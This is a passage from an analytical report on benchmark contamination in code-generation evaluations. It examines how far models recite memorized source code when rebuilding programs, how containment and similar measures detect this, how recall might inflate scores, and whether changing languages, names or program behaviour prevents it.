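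A variation is to change the task enough that the old answer becomes wrong. In *Memorize or Generalize?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for models that fail the changed task while writing something very similar to the original solution. This helps separate harmful recall from harmless reuse of common code, which similarity alone can't do.

### Looking for recall while the model works

Besides running these separate probes, testers can examine what a model writes during the benchmark task itself. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild three biological AI tools from a paper or just its abstract. They used a language model to check the record of each attempt for accurate details of the original code that were neither obvious nor in the supplied material. A separate program measured how much of the agent's code matched the original exactly in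 runs of at least 25 tokens.

The judge found clear or suggestive signs that the model remembered the program in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, a well-known open-source tool from 2022, and in 4 of 24 attempts at RFdiffusion3, which came out in 2025. It also flagged 3 of 24 attempts at a tool whose code has never been public. In all three, Qwen3.8 was working from the full paper, and the judge called the evidence only suggestive. These are probably false alarms, since Qwen3.8 is unlikely to have seen the code.

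The two measures often gave conflicting results. The judge flagged five of Qwen's six attempts at ProteinMPNN, but at most 0.2% of Qwen's code matched the original on average. Qwen may have remembered the program's design but not its code, or the judge may have mistaken expertise for memory. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overlap, averaging 6.3% when it got only the abstract of the ProteinMPNN paper.

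### What a clean result means

If a model fails to reproduce a program, the tester can conclude only that this probe didn't elicit recall. A different probe might, and even if no probe could, the program may still have been in the model's training data.

One reason is that companies may train models not to recite source code. In Cuadron and Gupta's probe, Claude Opus 5 refused 137 requests, about a third of the total, and reproduced 38 of the 270 blocks it attempted, or 14.1%. Its rate over all the blocks would be 9% if it could have reproduced none of those it refused, and 43% if it could have reproduced all of them. A refusal therefore shouldn't count as evidence that the model doesn't remember the code.

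The test prompt may also fail to trigger a memory that the benchmark would trigger. A longer prompt can elicit much more, as it did with *Beloved*. Repeated attempts help too, which is the idea behind *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). If a model has a 1% chance of reciting a passage on each try, it has about a 63% chance of reciting it at least once in 100 tries. An agent that works on a program for hours gets many chances to recall something. A text comparison can also miss functional memorization, as it would have in most of the cases that Meeus and colleagues found.

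Suppose that a model remembers 30% of a benchmark's programs, and that a probe flags half of those but also 10% of the others. Removing the flagged programs would lower the share that the model remembers from 30% to about 19%, but about 32% of the removed programs would be ones it didn't remember.

Even a true match doesn't show that the model used its memory. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 27 blocks exactly in Cuadron and Gupta's probe, but its solutions to the corresponding tasks contained on average only 20% of those blocks' lines. Its success rate was 4.6 points lower on the repositories it could partly recite than on the rest, but the 95% interval ran from 17.6 points lower to 7.9 points higher, so a moderate benefit from memory remains possible.

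## Do rebuilt programs contain the original code, and does that raise scores?

A completion probe shows what a model can recite when a tester asks. Testers can check what a model reproduced while it worked by comparing the finished program with the reference code. Ding and colleagues did this for all 13 models they tested on E2E-SWE, and their results are the best evidence so far on how much original code ends up in a rebuilt program.

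### Measuring the overlap

Ding and colleagues split each code file into overlapping windows of 12 tokens, each starting one token after the last. Call the collection of windows in the model's code $G$ and the collection in the reference code $R$. Their measure, containment, is the share of the model's windows that also occur in the reference code:

$$\text{containment} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}$$

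Suppose windows are three tokens long, the original contains `total = price * rate + fee`, and the model writes `cost = price * rate`. The model's line has three windows: `cost = price`, `= price *` and `price * rate`. The last two also occur in the original, so containment is two thirds.

The original line has five windows, and the model reproduced only two of them, or 40%. Containment divides by the size of the model's code, so it measures how much of the model's program also appears in the original, not how much of the original the model reproduced. If a model copies all 1,000 lines of its program from a 20,000-line original, containment is 100%, but the model has reproduced only about 5% of the original. The difference matters on E2E-SWE because models usually wrote much less code than the original programmers, especially for the larger targets.

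Containment also falls quickly when a model changes what it copies, because one changed token stops every window that includes it from matching. If a model recites a file but changes one token in ten at random, only $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, of its windows still match. Low containment is therefore weak evidence that the model worked independently. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) makes the same argument about coding agents that rewrite a program with its source code available. The paper concerns licensing and studies six open-source projects.

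High containment is easier to interpret, as long as we know how much overlap to expect from a model that hasn't memorized the original code. Two programs that do the same job will share some standard code and public function names.

### Which models reproduced the original

The overlap differs enormously between models:

| Model | Resolve rate | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
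|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| The other eight models | 11.7–61.2% | 11.1–33.3% | 0 | 0 |

Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each wrote programs made up mostly of code from the original program on 13–16% of the 186 tasks. On a few tasks, nearly all their code matched the original.

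The other eight models provide a rough baseline. They were given the same specifications, which deliberately leave the internal design open, and none exceeded 33.3% containment on any task. Standard code and required names would have raised their figures too. Containment of 75% or more is therefore very hard to explain without recall, and most of the tasks above 50% probably involved recall too. The baseline may be too high, since those eight models could also have reproduced some memorized code.

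Recitation also seems to have increased within the Claude family. Claude Opus 4.6 had no task above 50%, while the later Opus 4.8 had 24. Sonnet 5 had only two, so the increase wasn't uniform. Ding and colleagues don't explain these differences, which could come from different training data, more repetition of the same data, or a greater tendency to use remembered code.

In the probes from the previous section, Claude Opus 5 refused about a third of Cuadron and Gupta's requests to continue source code. On E2E-SWE, however, it reproduced large amounts of original code without being asked to. A model that refuses to recite code in a probe can evidently still reproduce code when building a program.

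The overlap figures come from one run per model, whereas the resolve rates are averages over four runs. A model might copy much more code in one run than in another, so the exact number of affected tasks is uncertain. But the gap between 24 tasks and none is much too large for this variation to explain.

### Other benchmarks find less copying

Alibaba Group's *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026) includes a test in which agents rebuild applications with graphical interfaces. The agent can click through the original application and look at its screens, but on desktop systems and Android it can't see the source code. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 58.1% across two kinds of tests, behavior and appearance. It passed every behavior test for only 2.8% of the applications.

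For four models, the Alibaba researchers counted how many lines of the original also appeared, character for character, in the rebuilt version. They first removed comments, common syntax and standard interface code, then divided the number of matching lines by the size of the original:

| Platform | Highest share of original lines reproduced | Median share |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | 3.2% | 0.06% |
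| Android | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| Ubuntu | 1.7% | 0.01% |
| Windows | 1.4% | 0.09% |

The two studies divide by different things, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the E2E-SWE result, even though they look like its reverse. The Alibaba measure divides by the length of the original, and the median rebuilt application was only 16.9% as long as its original, so a model that copied every line it wrote would typically have scored at most about 17%. Dividing by the length of a typical rebuilt application instead gives medians of roughly 0.1% to 0.5%. The macOS maximum would become about 19% if the length of that rebuild relative to its original was typical.

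Even after this correction, the typical overlap is tiny. The Alibaba researchers found short fragments and isolated pieces of logic in the highest-scoring cases, but no wholesale copying. They conclude that large-scale verbatim recall is unlikely to explain the scores, which seems right.

The overlap may be low partly because agents often switched to a different interface toolkit (the library that draws windows and buttons). When the original Ubuntu or macOS application used a web-based toolkit such as Electron, 75% of the rebuilt versions used the platform's native toolkit instead. Hardly any interface code could match line for line after such a switch. A model could still have memorized what the application does with its data and written that logic in new code, and *RECREATIONWORLD* acknowledges that exact matching would miss this.

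ProgramBench provides evidence about the code's structure rather than its wording. In the runs that passed at least 75% of the hidden tests, the median solution had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the original. Only 15% of these solutions were longer than the original, mostly for small programs. The model used fewer levels of folders than the original in 67% of the runs and more in only 2%.

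The models also wrote far fewer functions than the original programmers, though longer ones on average. GPT 5.4's median successful solution had 9 functions, compared with 88 in the originals. Its solutions were among the least like the originals in structure, even though it usually wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, as a model reproducing a memorized copy might.

Factors other than memory explain some of this difference. Models chose a different language from the original in half of all ProgramBench runs, and their most common choice, Python, usually needs fewer lines than C. A program can also pass 75% of the tests without including every feature. Still, a model that copied whole files from memory would tend to reproduce their functions and folders, and the typical successful solution reproduced neither.

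That doesn't rule out partial copying, since a 1,173-line program could consist entirely of code from a 3,068-line original. ProgramBench's structural evidence also comes from models released before May 2026. These don't include any of the three Claude models that copied heavily on E2E-SWE, and the one model in both studies, Claude Opus 4.6, copied little on E2E-SWE too. The ProgramBench result is therefore reasonable evidence about those older models, but little evidence about Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5.

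### Did copying raise the E2E-SWE scores?

If recall helped a lot, a model should resolve a larger share of the tasks on which it copied heavily than of the others. Ding and colleagues compared each model's resolve rate on tasks above 50% containment with its rate on the rest. The rate on the high-containment tasks was 0.6 percentage points lower for Claude Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8. They remark that substantial overlap falls far short of guaranteeing success.

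The figures for Opus 5 show how much is at stake. If $x$ is its resolve rate on the other 161 tasks, then

$$25\,(x + 9.6) + 161\,x = 186 \times 67.7$$

which gives $x \approx 66.4$. Opus 5 therefore resolved about 66.4% of the low-overlap tasks and 76% of the high-overlap ones, or 19 of 25. (This assumes that the 9.6-point difference, like the score, holds over all four runs.)

One simple way to adjust the score is to drop the high-overlap tasks, which leaves a score of 66.4%. Another simple but much harsher way is to keep all 186 tasks and count every success on the high-overlap ones as a failure.

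| Model | Reported score | Without the high-overlap tasks | If recall explains every success on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 65.4% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 51.2% | 44.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.2%, and its containment never exceeded 14.4%. Opus 5 and Fable 5 probably stay ahead of it under the first adjustment, although the comparison isn't exact because Sol's score still includes all 186 tasks. Both fall below it under the second. Opus 5 would be level with Sol if about 12 of its 19 high-overlap successes were due to recall. Fable 5 would be level if about 8 of its 19 were.

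The harsh adjustment almost certainly lowers Opus 5's score too much, because it assumes the model would have failed all 25 tasks without recall. Opus 5 resolved two thirds of the tasks on which it copied little. If it would have resolved the same share of these 25 without recall, then recall added about 1.3 points to its score.

That estimate depends on the 25 tasks being about as hard as the rest. If they are harder and Opus 5 would have resolved only half of them without recall, recall inflated its score by 3.5 points. If they are easier and it would have resolved 80%, recall slightly lowered its score. Ding and colleagues could check the tasks' difficulty by looking at how GPT-5.6 Sol did on them. If Sol resolved about 61%, they are probably about as hard as the rest. If it resolved far fewer, recall probably helped Opus 5 more than the simple comparison suggests.

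The 9.6-point difference is also very uncertain, because it comes from only 25 tasks. Treating each task as a single pass or failure, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{25} + \frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{161}} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 9 points lower to 28 points higher on the high-overlap tasks. Even the top of that range would mean an inflation of only about 4 points, if the tasks are otherwise comparable, because they make up just 13% of the benchmark.

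Opus 4.8 resolved 51.9% of the tasks, about 29 points more than Opus 4.6, which resolved 22.6%. Counting every high-overlap success as recall removes only about 7 of those points, so most of the improvement came on tasks where Opus 4.8 didn't copy heavily.

None of these adjustments covers all kinds of recall. A model might remember one crucial function and write everything else itself, which would barely affect containment. It might also reproduce the original's logic in different code (functional memorization). GPT-5.6 Sol's low containment is good evidence that it didn't recite the programs, but it could still have benefited from remembering how they work.

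### Why did some heavily copied programs fail?

Opus 5 failed about a quarter of the tasks on which most of its code matched the original, even though the original passes every test. A program with high containment can still be incomplete. The model may have accurately reproduced several files from memory but left out a feature that the tests check.

Version differences are another possible cause. Ding and colleagues fix each target program at one version and check the tests against it. A model that has memorized an older release could copy it almost perfectly and still get some behavior wrong. The model also has to write a setup script that installs the finished project in a clean environment, and a mistake in that script could make the whole task fail.

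### Recall may matter more on NL2Repo-Bench

The same models' results on NL2Repo-Bench suggest a larger effect. Ding and colleagues ran all 13 models on its 104 tasks without internet access, mainly to show that the benchmark separates strong models less well than E2E-SWE does. Most models resolved 8–15 tasks, while Claude Opus 5 resolved 23 (22.1%) and Fable 5 resolved 20 (19.2%).

The five models with at least one E2E-SWE task above 50% containment took the top five places on NL2Repo-Bench. Opus 5 and Fable 5 led, followed by Kimi K3, which resolved 14.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, which resolved 13.5% each. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 had placed only eighth and ninth on E2E-SWE. GPT-5.6 Sol placed third on E2E-SWE but last on NL2Repo-Bench, where it resolved 7.7%.

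One would expect this if remembering the original program helps a model meet requirements that the task doesn't state. Such requirements should be rarer on E2E-SWE. Ding and colleagues suggest that incomplete descriptions and overly strict tests make many NL2Repo-Bench tasks practically unsolvable, at least for a model that doesn't remember the original.

The evidence is only suggestive. Each model had one run, and adjacent places from third to sixth differed by at most one task. GPT-5.5 came sixth with 13 tasks, one fewer than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Four of the five models that copied are also from one company, so they may share some other advantage, such as a habit of choosing conventional names. Measuring containment in the NL2Repo-Bench solutions themselves would be a much better test.

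### Evidence from related tasks

Cuadron and Gupta asked a similar question about changes to existing projects. They compared how often a model completed a series of 20 changes in projects whose code it could partly recite and in the rest. Three of their four models were also the heavy copiers on E2E-SWE:

| Model | Difference on E2E-SWE, high-overlap tasks minus the rest | Difference in Cuadron and Gupta's test, recited projects minus the rest (95% interval) |
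|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | −0.6 points | −7.2 points (−24.4 to +10.5) |
| Claude Opus 5 | +9.6 points | +8.9 points (−4.6 to +21.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +5.3 points | +10.6 points (−7.3 to +28.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | −4.6 points (−17.6 to +7.9) |

For each of the three models included in both studies, the difference has the same direction in both. This might mean that recall helps the Opus models somewhat and Fable 5 not at all, but the intervals are so wide that the pattern could easily be chance. Cuadron and Gupta warn that "nonsignificance is not equivalence", meaning that failing to detect an effect doesn't show there isn't one.

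They also examined the code that the models submitted, which is closer to what Ding and colleagues measured. For each of ten models, they compared the 10% of its changes that most resembled the original programmers' changes with the 10% that least resembled them. The difference in pass rate between the two groups ranged from −1.4 to +2.7 points, and every interval included zero. Easy changes would tend to produce both similar code and high pass rates, which could create a difference even without recall. The lack of a clear difference is therefore fairly good evidence that copying had little effect on these tasks. But each change was much smaller than a program, and only 1.8% to 5.2% of the changes were nearly verbatim.

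As an unusual check, Muthupandiyan and colleagues also ran the original code for ReproBAIT's biology tools under the agents' conditions. One of these tools, ProteinMPNN, is an AI model that proposes an amino acid sequence for a given protein shape. The agents had 12 hours on one graphics processor to build and train their own version. A model trained with the original code for the same time on the same hardware reached 89% of the published tool's score.

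Claude Opus 5 averaged 101.0% when given only the paper's abstract and 109.5% when given the full paper. A perfect copy of the original code would therefore have scored lower than Opus 5 did in either case. On average, Opus 5's code also overlapped more with the original when it had only the abstract (6.3%) than when it had the full paper (at most 1.9%), so the average score was lower where more code was copied.

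Opus 5 may still have recalled the general design and improved on it. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also ran the original code without adjusting it for the short training time. The result applies only to tasks in which a program can outperform the original. In a clone-from-spec benchmark, a perfect copy of the right version gets full marks by definition.

### What MirrorCode's memorization screen can show

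Epoch AI compared the MirrorCode results with its memorization screen. Models rebuilt several target programs that the screen didn't flag and failed to rebuild some that it did.

The successes suggest that a model can rebuild a program without reciting it, and the failures show that having memorized some of a program isn't enough. These results are good evidence against the most pessimistic view, that models succeed on MirrorCode only by reproducing memorized code, and they support Epoch AI's conclusion that memorization didn't dominate the results.

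The successes are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because a program may pass a screen for recited text even if the model has partly memorized its logic.

These results also don't measure score inflation, which depends on how the models would have done on the flagged programs without recall. If the flagged programs are much larger than the others, the models could have benefited greatly from memory even if success rates in the two groups are equal.

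Program size is a serious problem for such comparisons because it strongly affects success. On ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues found that models consistently did better on simple command-line tools such as fzf, which searches lists, than on FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter. FFmpeg and PHP are among the most famous programs in the benchmark, so models have presumably seen much of their code, but whatever they remembered didn't make up for the programs' size.

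Popularity can bias the comparison in either direction. Famous programs are more likely to fail the screen, and some, such as interpreters, are very large, which would hide a benefit from recall. But many Unix utilities are famous and small. If most of the flagged programs were like these, models would do better on them even without recall.

Epoch AI could get closer to an estimate by comparing flagged and unflagged programs of similar size, but 25 targets are too few for a precise one. If the screen flagged half of them and models rebuilt about half of each group, the difference in success rates would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Testing each program in several languages helps less than testing more programs would, because a model that can rebuild a program in one language can often do so in another.

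Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with a solve rate of 56% when it came out in June. The screen is some evidence that a good part of that 56% reflects real ability, but it can't show whether the score is inflated by 2 points or by 15.

### Comparing runs on the same program

All of these comparisons are between different groups of programs, which may differ in difficulty. A better design would compare attempts at the same program. If a model attempts the same task many times, it may reproduce the original code in some attempts and write something quite different in others, and a tester can compare the scores of the two sets of attempts.

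The blog post *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (nickcheng0921, 2026) describes running a DeepSeek model on a few ProgramBench tasks. In one of four attempts at cmatrix, a terminal animation, the model put the original authors' names at the top of its code. It could hardly have produced those names unless its training data included something about the project. The other three attempts produced different code and passed 99% of the tests, so the model could evidently score that high without openly reproducing the original.

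The blogger suggests that the scores may be high because the models memorized cmatrix thoroughly, or because the tests are easy, since an animation is hard to check automatically. Four attempts at one of the easiest targets aren't enough to show which explanation is right, and the models may also have drawn on memory to write the three versions without the authors' names.

Ding and colleagues could do this on a useful scale because they ran every model four times on all 186 tasks. For each task, they could compare the runs in which a model copied heavily with those in which it copied little, which would keep program size and popularity the same. If the heavy-copying runs passed no more often, that would be much stronger evidence that recitation doesn't raise scores than anything in the current results. It still wouldn't show how much the model gained from logic it remembered in every run.

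## Does changing the programming language or the specification prevent recall?

Benchmark designers can try to make recall useless instead of measuring it. The mildest way is to require a different programming language, so that the model can't submit the original code unchanged. Designers can also change the names and wording in the specification to try to stop the model from recognizing the program. The most drastic way is to change the program's behavior, so that an exact copy of the original fails the tests.

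All of these changes can also make a task harder for a model that has not memorized the program, so a lower score alone does not show that the model had been relying on recall.

### Requiring a different language

ProgramBench normally lets the model write in any language. In a separate set of runs, Yang and colleagues required a language different from the original program's. They expected this to prevent models from repeating code from their training data.

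Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 had what Yang and colleagues call "meaningful drops" in their scores. All three GPT models improved, each by 4.2%, and the other four models scored about the same. No model had resolved a task in the ordinary runs, so these scores are presumably the average share of tests passed. The models nearly always followed the rule, mostly by switching to Python, whose share of the solutions rose from 36% to 51%.

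The result is mild evidence against widespread recitation, because if most models had been reciting original code, most of them should have done worse under the rule. But it doesn't isolate the effect of recall, partly because models had already chosen a different language in half of the ordinary runs, so the rule changed little. If recited code added 10 points to every same-language run and nothing to the others, the rule would lower the average by only 5 points.

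The rule also probably forced far more language changes on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, the two models whose scores fell, than on GPT 5.4. Nearly all the target programs are in Rust, Go, C or C++, and none is in Python, so a model that writes in Python always complies. GPT 5.4 already wrote 79% of its solutions in Python, so the rule could have changed its choice in at most 21% of runs. Opus 4.7 used Python in only 14% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 20%, and both favored Rust and Go.

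GPT 5.4's improvement is hard to explain by the change of language alone. If 4.2% means percentage points, the runs that had to switch languages would have needed to gain at least 20 points on average to account for it, and GPT 5.4 normally passes only 38% of the tests. Some of the gain probably came from chance or from another effect of the new instructions.

Models are also better at some languages than others. Yang and colleagues suggest that models don't reliably choose the language that suits them best, so the rule may have pushed some toward a language they write better. Likewise, Opus 4.7 may have done worse only because it is better at writing Rust than Python.

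The copying that Ding and colleagues found on E2E-SWE does little to explain the Claude drops, because Opus 4.6, the only model in both studies, wasn't one of the models that copied heavily.

Changing the programming language would leave much of what a model has memorized usable, even in a perfectly designed experiment. A model that has memorized tidetab's rule about station numbers and 37 can write it as easily in Rust as in Python. Popular programs also tend to have ports in other languages. jq is written in C, but a model told to avoid C could reproduce gojq, a well-known Go version.

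### Rare languages

MirrorCode assigns the language, which avoids the uneven effect of ProgramBench's rule. Its leaderboard generally pairs Go with Ada, which Epoch AI describes as low-resource, meaning models have had relatively little Ada code to learn from. Few of the target programs are likely to have an Ada version, so models probably have little Ada code to reproduce from memory.

Comparing a model's Go and Ada scores would be more informative than the ProgramBench experiment because the program stays the same. But the leaderboard combines the two languages into one score per model. If a model did equally well in both, it would be unlikely to have succeeded by reciting Go code. If it did worse in Ada, the reason could be either recall of Go code or weaker Ada skills.

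*SWE-AGI* (2026) goes further by using MoonBit, a language so new that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues expect training data to contain little of it. In each of the benchmark's 22 tasks, a model must build a system such as a CSV parser, a Lua front end or jq. The model gets published standards and other reference documents, fixed function declarations, and 10% of the tests. The finished code is typically 1,000 to 10,000 lines long.

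GPT-5.3 Codex passed every hidden test on 19 tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex on 17, Claude Opus 4.6 on 15 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 10. Most of the systems the tasks asked for didn't exist in MoonBit, so these results are good evidence that models can write substantial software without reproducing memorized code. The models may still have used memorized designs, because most of the systems have well-known open-source versions in other languages.

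The jq task gives a slight hint of this. Of the eight tasks in the hardest group, it was the only one that all four models solved and the only one that Opus 4.5 solved. The models may have remembered how jq works, or jq may just be easier than the others. Fame can't be the whole explanation, because Lua's original implementation is also famous and Opus 4.5 failed that task, though it passed 96.4% of the tests.

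SWE-AGI also allows web searches. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that searches help less when no similar MoonBit program exists, but a model could find a C version and translate it. On the medium tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 used 10.2% of its logged actions to look at resources outside the project. The benchmark therefore makes it hard for a model to recite finished code, but the model can still look up the logic.

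A rare language also tests whether the model can use that language at all. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), o3-mini had the best result on the harder MoonBit tasks, at 1%. The models in SWE-AGI probably did better largely because most were newer and they could compile and test their code repeatedly. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* also found that models often did about as well in low-resource languages as in mainstream ones. If that holds for Ada, then Ada is a fairer choice than MoonBit for weaker models, though models have also had more Ada code to memorize.

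*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) takes the idea to an extreme by using esoteric languages, which have little practical use. GitHub has 340 to over 60,000 times as many repositories in Python as in these languages. But *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that agents can get around the problem by metaprogramming, which means writing code that produces or manipulates other code. An agent that wrote a Python program to generate the esoteric code could still use some of the Python it remembers.

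The choice of language can also change which skill a benchmark measures. In the metaprogramming study, six agents' scores varied much more on the esoteric languages than on three mainstream coding benchmarks. A rebuilding benchmark in such a language would partly measure how well a model adapts to the language, which isn't what most readers want to know.

### Disguising the program

A designer could instead keep the language and hide the program's identity. For example, the designer might rename jq "tansy", change the option `--raw-output` to `--plain`, change the error messages and have a language model rewrite the manual. This would remove the program's name, an obvious cue for recall.

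The model could still recognize jq by running it. Anyone who knows the tool would recognize a filter like `.[] | select(.age > 30)`, which picks out records with an age above 30. The designer could invent a new syntax for filters, but the filter language makes up most of jq, so the result would be close to a new program. Other targets are even easier to recognize under a new name, such as cmatrix, which fills the terminal with falling characters.

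Tests that require exact output also limit what designers can change. If jq's message "Cannot iterate over null" is reworded, the runnable copy and every affected test need the same wording, or a correct program will fail. Designers can make them match by editing the source, recompiling it and recording the new output. But a disguised FFmpeg still has to produce files that ordinary video players can open. E2E-SWE provides no runnable copy, so leaving one detail out of a rewritten specification could make a task impossible.

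The closest experiments concern bug fixing. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised SWE-bench Verified tasks in four ways. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files, functions and other parts of the project, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. A translation layer converted names in both directions, so Django's `QuerySet` appeared to the model as `LedgerSuite` while the original project ran underneath.

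| Model | Original tasks solved | Reworded report | New names | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Reordering or rewriting the code lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points under all four changes, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on 300 tasks chosen because they showed the strongest signs of memorization.

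Rewording the tasks barely changed the scores, even though human experts had found signs that each model remembered more than 65% of the tasks. Changing names affected the scores much more. This suggests that paraphrasing the manual in a rebuilding benchmark would do little to prevent recall if the program kept its name and commands.

The drops don't show that models had been reciting fixes, because names also help a model navigate a project. In the two models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, over 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps with the disguise and 37 without it, and submitted the same fix both times. A model that rebuilds a program has no existing code to explore, so part of this effect wouldn't apply.

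Chen and colleagues also checked whether the disguise simply makes tasks harder. On 110 bug-fixing tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, the model solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the model solved so few tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the number of tasks the model solved by about a quarter. The same proportional drop on the newer tasks would be only four or five tasks, which chance variation could easily offset.

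### How much of a drop comes from memory?

A more careful experiment shows that a drop in success rate can be misleading. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications in TLA+, a language engineers use to check the designs of complex systems for errors. They replaced the names in 111 tasks with random ones of the same length. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 28.3% to 18.2%, which many researchers would take as a sign of memorization.

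Most of the drop came from the grading. In 78 of the tasks, the checker required at least one name that the description never mentioned. One task, for example, required the names `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty`. A model could guess `TypeOK`, a common convention in TLA+, but after the renaming the checker required `Octvcq`, which no model could guess. Opus 4.8 fell from 11.3% to zero on these 78 tasks. When Bisharat and colleagues graded by behavior instead, on the 90 tasks where they could, its score fell only from 38.4% to 35.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5 scored 10.9% both before and after the renaming.

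The same thing could happen on a rebuilding benchmark that reuses the original tests. If NL2Repo-Bench's tests import a function that the description never names, a model might guess the original name but couldn't guess a random replacement.

As Singh did in *LeakScale*, Bisharat and colleagues then trained two copies of a model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on different halves of the tasks. This allowed them to separate the effect of memory from the difficulty of working with strange names:

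$$\text{drop due to memory} = (\text{original} - \text{renamed})_{\text{seen}} - (\text{original} - \text{renamed})_{\text{unseen}}$$

Renaming lowered scores by about 8.2 points on tasks the model had trained on and 4.9 points on tasks it hadn't, so memory accounted for about 3.3 points of the drop. Without the unseen tasks, a tester might have attributed the whole 8.2-point drop to memory. For a second model, Gemma 4 31B, the estimated memory effect was similar, at 3.6 points, but scores on unseen tasks fell by only 1.3 points. Both memory estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

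Renaming didn't remove all the benefit of training. Training on a task improved Qwen's performance by 7.6 points on the original version and 4.2 points on the renamed one. The 3.3 points therefore measure only the part of recall that renaming blocked, which was less than half. The study used short specifications, and the models trained on each answer together with the exact task description. When Bisharat and colleagues trained models on the TLA+ files alone, which is closer to ordinary pretraining, they found no effect on success rates. But if random names leave much of the benefit in place, renaming jq without changing its behavior probably would too.

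Results on individual tasks can be weak evidence of recall. *SpecPath* (2026) gave agents the same final requirements through different histories of revisions. The average results were almost identical, but in more than a third of cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one equivalent version. If a model rebuilds jq from the original manual but fails with a paraphrase, the difference could be this kind of variation.

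A small drop in success rates doesn't rule out recall either. *Reveree* (2026) reports that models could recall the answers to some reverse-engineering puzzles from the descriptions alone. Yet renaming and paraphrasing those puzzles changed success rates by at most 5 points. The models may have recognized the altered puzzles, or they may have been able to solve them without recall.

### Changing what the program does

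The strongest control makes the remembered answer wrong. Consider cal, a small Unix program that prints calendars. Britain switched from the Julian to the Gregorian calendar in 1752, and the traditional version of cal reproduces the switch by jumping from September 2 to September 14. A designer could move the switch to June 1741, an arbitrary date, and update the documentation and the runnable copy to match. Some tests would then separate a model that follows the new specification from one that reproduces the old program:

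| Month to print | Original cal | Altered cal |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 31 days, starting on a Friday | The same |
| September 1752 | Jumps from the 2nd to the 14th | 30 days, starting on a Friday |
| June 1741 | 30 days | Jumps from the 2nd to the 14th |
| January 1745 | Starts on a Tuesday | Starts on a Friday |

A recited copy of cal passes the March 2024 test and fails the other three. If the model adds a special case for June 1741, the program passes that test too, but it still fails the January 1745 test because the model hasn't moved the switch for the years in between.

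Wrong answers can also reveal recall. If the new program skips 11 days in September 1752, although nothing in the specification mentions that year, the model almost certainly used something it remembered, because an ordinary bug would be unlikely to produce exactly the old output. The model might have remembered British history rather than cal, so an arbitrary quirk of a program would make an even better test.

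However, a model that remembers all of cal can pass every test by changing one date in the code. A model that reproduces the original program and ignores the altered specification will fail, but one that follows the specification can still rely on memory for most of the work. A deeper change, such as an eight-day week, would affect the layout and the date arithmetic and leave less of the old code usable. It would also make the task stranger, and with enough changes the task becomes writing a new program.

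A runnable copy or visible tests weaken the control further. On MirrorCode, if a model reproduced the old cal from memory, any visible tests of the switch would fail, and the model could correct its code. The hidden tests would then detect only errors in altered behavior that the model had not checked.

Altered tasks needn't take much work to make. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) describes an automated way to alter tasks in a benchmark of code understanding. A language model changes the facts in a project's tests, and software runs the changed tests to get the new correct answers. ProgramBench and MirrorCode already grade by comparing output with the original program's, so their designers could alter the program and record its new output in much the same way.

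The main experiment on altered coding tasks comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), whose *Memorize or Generalize?* now has the title *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*. They used two sets of Python tasks, the fairly simple MBPP+ and the harder BigCodeBench. For each task, GPT-5 changed one central piece of logic in the correct solution, then rewrote the description to match while keeping most of the wording. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured the relative drop in accuracy:

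$$\text{relative drop} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on altered tasks}}{\text{accuracy on original tasks}}\right)$$

| Tasks | Mean relative drop, reworded only | Mean relative drop, altered logic |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0% | 11.8% |
| BigCodeBench | 5.4% | 45.9% |

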